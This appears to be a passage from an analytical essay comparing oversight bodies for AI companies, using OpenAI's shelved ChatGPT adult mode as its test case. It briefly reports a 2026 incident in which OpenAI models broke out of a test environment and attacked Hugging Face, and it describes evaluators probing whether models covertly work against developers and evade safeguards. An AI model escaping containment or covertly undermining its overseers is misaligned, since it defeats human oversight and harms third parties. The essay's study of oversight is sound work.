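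Some boards have changed what companies sell, which is the best evidence that such boards can be more than show. Facial recognition would have been an obvious addition to Axon's cameras, but Axon left it out on its board's advice. Axon may have had other reasons, such as the technology's poor accuracy, but board members also used their position to publish criticism that Axon would have preferred to avoid. Friedman told The Record that people in civil-liberties and racial-justice groups, where working with Axon had been controversial, later wrote that it was good that the board had done the work and had stopped when it did.

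A fair test of ethics-washing is whether a company has given up something valuable because of its advisers, and whether the public can find out when it rejects their advice. Axon met both conditions until 2022. OpenAI is not known to have given up anything valuable because of its council, and the public learned that it had rejected the council's advice only through a leak. This doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted the council for show, since it may have privately dropped other ideas on the council's advice, but outsiders cannot check.

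The three earlier cases are also a poor basis for judging advisory boards in general. Only Axon's board collapsed because the company had rejected its advice. Google's ended over its membership, and Twitter's ended under a new owner. Advice that a company quietly accepts rarely becomes news. Even Axon had followed its board's advice on facial recognition in 2019.

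## Bodies that can publish, demand an answer or stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a small group of board members, can halt a release, a power the well-being council lacked. There is no public evidence that the committee reviewed adult mode. Other arrangements give outsiders more power than the council had, though not a veto over releases. Outside organisations that work inside an AI company as embedded assessors can publish what they find. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts and require a public answer to its policy recommendations.

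### The Safety and Security Committee

In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee an independent part of its board. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman left the committee that year. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined it in September 2026. None of the five has a background in mental health or child development, the fields of most of the council's members.

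Executives brief the committee on safety evaluations for major model releases, and the committee can delay a release until they address its concerns. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure to raise money more easily, and California and Delaware asked for commitments in return for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is dated 27 October, soon after Altman promised erotica.

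Under that agreement, the committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit, which controls the company that runs the business. The company must give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt the release of "models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

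The committee's authority is binding, and someone outside OpenAI can enforce it. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, argued in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

The committee has used its power at least twice. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he had to testify in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He also said that nobody had pushed back, according to a later review by Not For Private Gain (2026).

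### Whether the committee could have reviewed adult mode

Kolter told O'Brien that his committee's remit covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including the effects of AI models on people's mental health. The phrase "AI systems" in the California agreement could also easily include a chatbot with a new setting. OpenAI promised in the same agreement to keep reducing risks to teenagers, but the agreement gives that duty to the company and not specifically to the committee.

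Other evidence suggests that the committee has a narrower role. OpenAI promised it briefings on "major model releases", and a new ChatGPT setting may not count. The company has not published how it interprets "safety and security", and the fullest description of the committee's powers is apparently in an unpublished document from September 2024. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published after the halt, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Emotional dependence would fit, at best, under harmful manipulation.

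Whether the committee could have reviewed adult mode could depend on how OpenAI built it. If OpenAI had only added an instruction lifting the erotica rule for adults, there would have been no new model to review. But the Financial Times's sources described engineers training models on sexual material, and a retrained model looks much more like what the committee usually reviews. The committee could therefore probably have chosen to review adult mode, but it is much less clear that anyone at OpenAI had to bring it the plan.

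No known OpenAI statement about the delays or the halt mentions the committee. Kolter did not identify the two releases he testified about, so adult mode could in theory have been one of them. But he spoke of delaying "models", and nothing links his testimony to adult mode.

When OpenAI's directors decide a safety question, they must ignore what the decision might earn or cost stockholders. The reported role of investors is therefore evidence that OpenAI did not treat adult mode as a safety question. The evidence is weak because the rule applies to directors, and executives may have halted the feature without asking them.

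The committee may also lack the time for such questions. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it has its own staff. The campaign doubted that the committee could properly oversee the aftermath of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within three years at 15 percent, and a member with that estimate would have good reason to spend little time on erotica.

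### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026, nearly eight months after it halted adult mode. In the passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI gives each a different task:

- Apollo Research will test whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
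- METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for good results.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

None of these tasks covers age prediction, erotica or emotional dependence. Transluce's work on manipulation comes closest, since a chatbot that made users feel guilty about leaving would be manipulating them.

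Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who will work at its offices for six weeks from early December. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce accepts no payment. It controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

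Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under a similar term, assessors of adult mode could have warned OpenAI before the launch but not the public, because any model OpenAI had trained for it would have been internal until then.

Apollo has six people and four months for its pilot with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot.

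OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to fix problems before they were made public. A delay is sensible for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit, but less sensible for a judgement that a product should not launch, because the warning could arrive after the launch.

Transluce, whose team is visiting OpenAI for six weeks, takes disputes first to a contact at the company, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can go to the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's report without redactions. No published document describes a comparable way for the council, whose advisers had served for months, to reach the people who can stop a release.

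The programme is narrower than Altman had led people to expect. In September he promised assessors "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors could not read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet existed for such work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

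Apollo has since said that OpenAI narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether models would act against users or whether safeguards would catch models that did.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, announced a more generous arrangement a month earlier. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the evaluators'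 conclusions.

In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

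Readers of such a report must largely take METR's word for its conclusions. Still, NPR writes that the report raised concern about how close companies were to AI that builds its own successors, and some people in the field called for new regulation. The council's members had no known right to publish even the conclusion they reached in January.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's board began hearing cases in 2020. Users can appeal to it when Facebook or Instagram removes a post or leaves one up, and Meta can refer cases itself. Meta must carry out the board's decision on the post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta can reject, but it must respond publicly within 60 days.

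The board's best-known case involved Donald Trump's accounts. In May 2021 it upheld his suspension but ruled that it could not be open-ended, and the company then set a term of two years. The board has much less control over Meta's general direction. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The board could not stop the changes, and later criticised Meta for acting hastily.

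Meta pays for the board through a trust and chose its first co-chairs, who then helped choose the other members. This protects members more than direct appointment would, although the money still comes from the company they judge.

### The five bodies compared

| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | Must the company reply? | Can it publish? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's well-being council | OpenAI | What OpenAI chooses to present | No known duty | No published right | No |
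| Safety and Security Committee | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | Safety evaluations and reports; the chair can attend the company's board meetings | Yes, its decisions are binding | It keeps its proceedings confidential | Yes |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI chooses the organisations and, at least for Transluce, approves the staff | Agreed models, tests and records | No known duty to act on findings | Yes, with redactions and possible delays | No |
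| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | No known duty to act on findings | Yes, with redactions but no veto | No |
| Meta's Oversight Board | At first Meta and the co-chairs; later the board and its trustees | Appealed posts and information from Meta | Yes, within 60 days for recommendations | Yes | No, but it can overrule decisions on posts |

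### The January dispute under each power

If the council had been able to publish, the public could have read its objections six to ten weeks before the Journal's March article, depending on the date of the meeting. Members could have explained whether they opposed erotica altogether or only an early launch, and any who had doubts could have said so. OpenAI might have removed internal figures, such as the 12 percent error rate for minors, but under terms like METR's it could not have hidden the conclusion. Publication would probably have done more to inform the public than to change OpenAI's actions, because the company had other strong reasons to stop in March.

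If OpenAI had been required to reply publicly within 60 days, its answer would have been due between early March and the start of April. It would have had to explain how ChatGPT would detect dependence and why it considered its age checks good enough. But it could still have launched adult mode before the deadline, since it was aiming for a first-quarter release. Such a requirement would be useful for a new product only if the company had to answer before the launch.

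Embedded assessors could have checked the facts, which the council could not do. Starting in mid-January, they could have tested age prediction on new accounts with false birth dates and checked whether ChatGPT would abandon an erotic scene when a user mentioned suicide. OpenAI would have had the results in six weeks, by about the end of February, though that would have been too short a time to learn whether erotica makes people dependent over a year.

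The Oversight Board's power over individual posts would have helped least. A panel with that power over ChatGPT could rule that a conversation should have ended sooner, but only after the harm had occurred. Facebook posts usually have an audience that can complain, but the only person in an erotic chat is the user, who would be unlikely to appeal if attached to the chatbot.

Only the power to stop a release could have blocked adult mode against the executives' wishes. If the council could have referred its objections to the Safety and Security Committee, the committee could have required identity checks or a small trial before a general launch, or it might have heard both sides and approved the plan. The result by the end of March would probably have been the same, with no adult mode, but a committee decision could have set conditions for a later release. That decision would also have rested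 on safety, so OpenAI could not properly have reversed it just because erotica began to look more profitable.

A right of referral would be a modest change. OpenAI would only have to give the council access to the committee similar to what it has given Transluce, and confirm that the committee's remit covers product features. The committee already has the authority, and OpenAI would not have to give the council's eight part-time advisers a veto.

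### The costs of stronger powers

Outside review can delay protections as well as risky features. If every change to ChatGPT's treatment of vulnerable users had needed outside approval, parental controls and Trusted Contact might have arrived later. Requiring approval only for features that OpenAI itself considers unsuitable for minors would avoid most of this delay, but the company could then be tempted to describe a risky feature as suitable for everyone.

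A body with more power can also be less open. The committee can stop a release, but the public learned that it had twice asked for delays only because Kolter testified in a lawsuit. If the committee had quietly blocked adult mode, outsiders might know less about the reasons than they do now from the leak. Some secrecy is justified because assessors see trade secrets and information that could help attackers. But if an independent body can never explain its decisions, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it does anything.

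All these bodies risk capture, which means coming to share the interests of the company they oversee. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the restructuring in September 2026, every director of OpenAI's nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which the campaign fears could bias the committee towards faster releases. Assessors depend on the company for access and may want to be invited back. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role resembled contract work, and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence of independence.

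Giving experts a veto would also let unelected people decide what adults may read and write in private. Clinicians mostly meet people who have been harmed, so they may underestimate how many others would use erotica without trouble. Letting experts delay a release for a few months, with published reasons, would limit adults less than a veto. The company would then have to produce evidence, accept conditions or openly overrule the experts. OpenAI's executives are also unelected, and they have put adult mode on hold with no end date.
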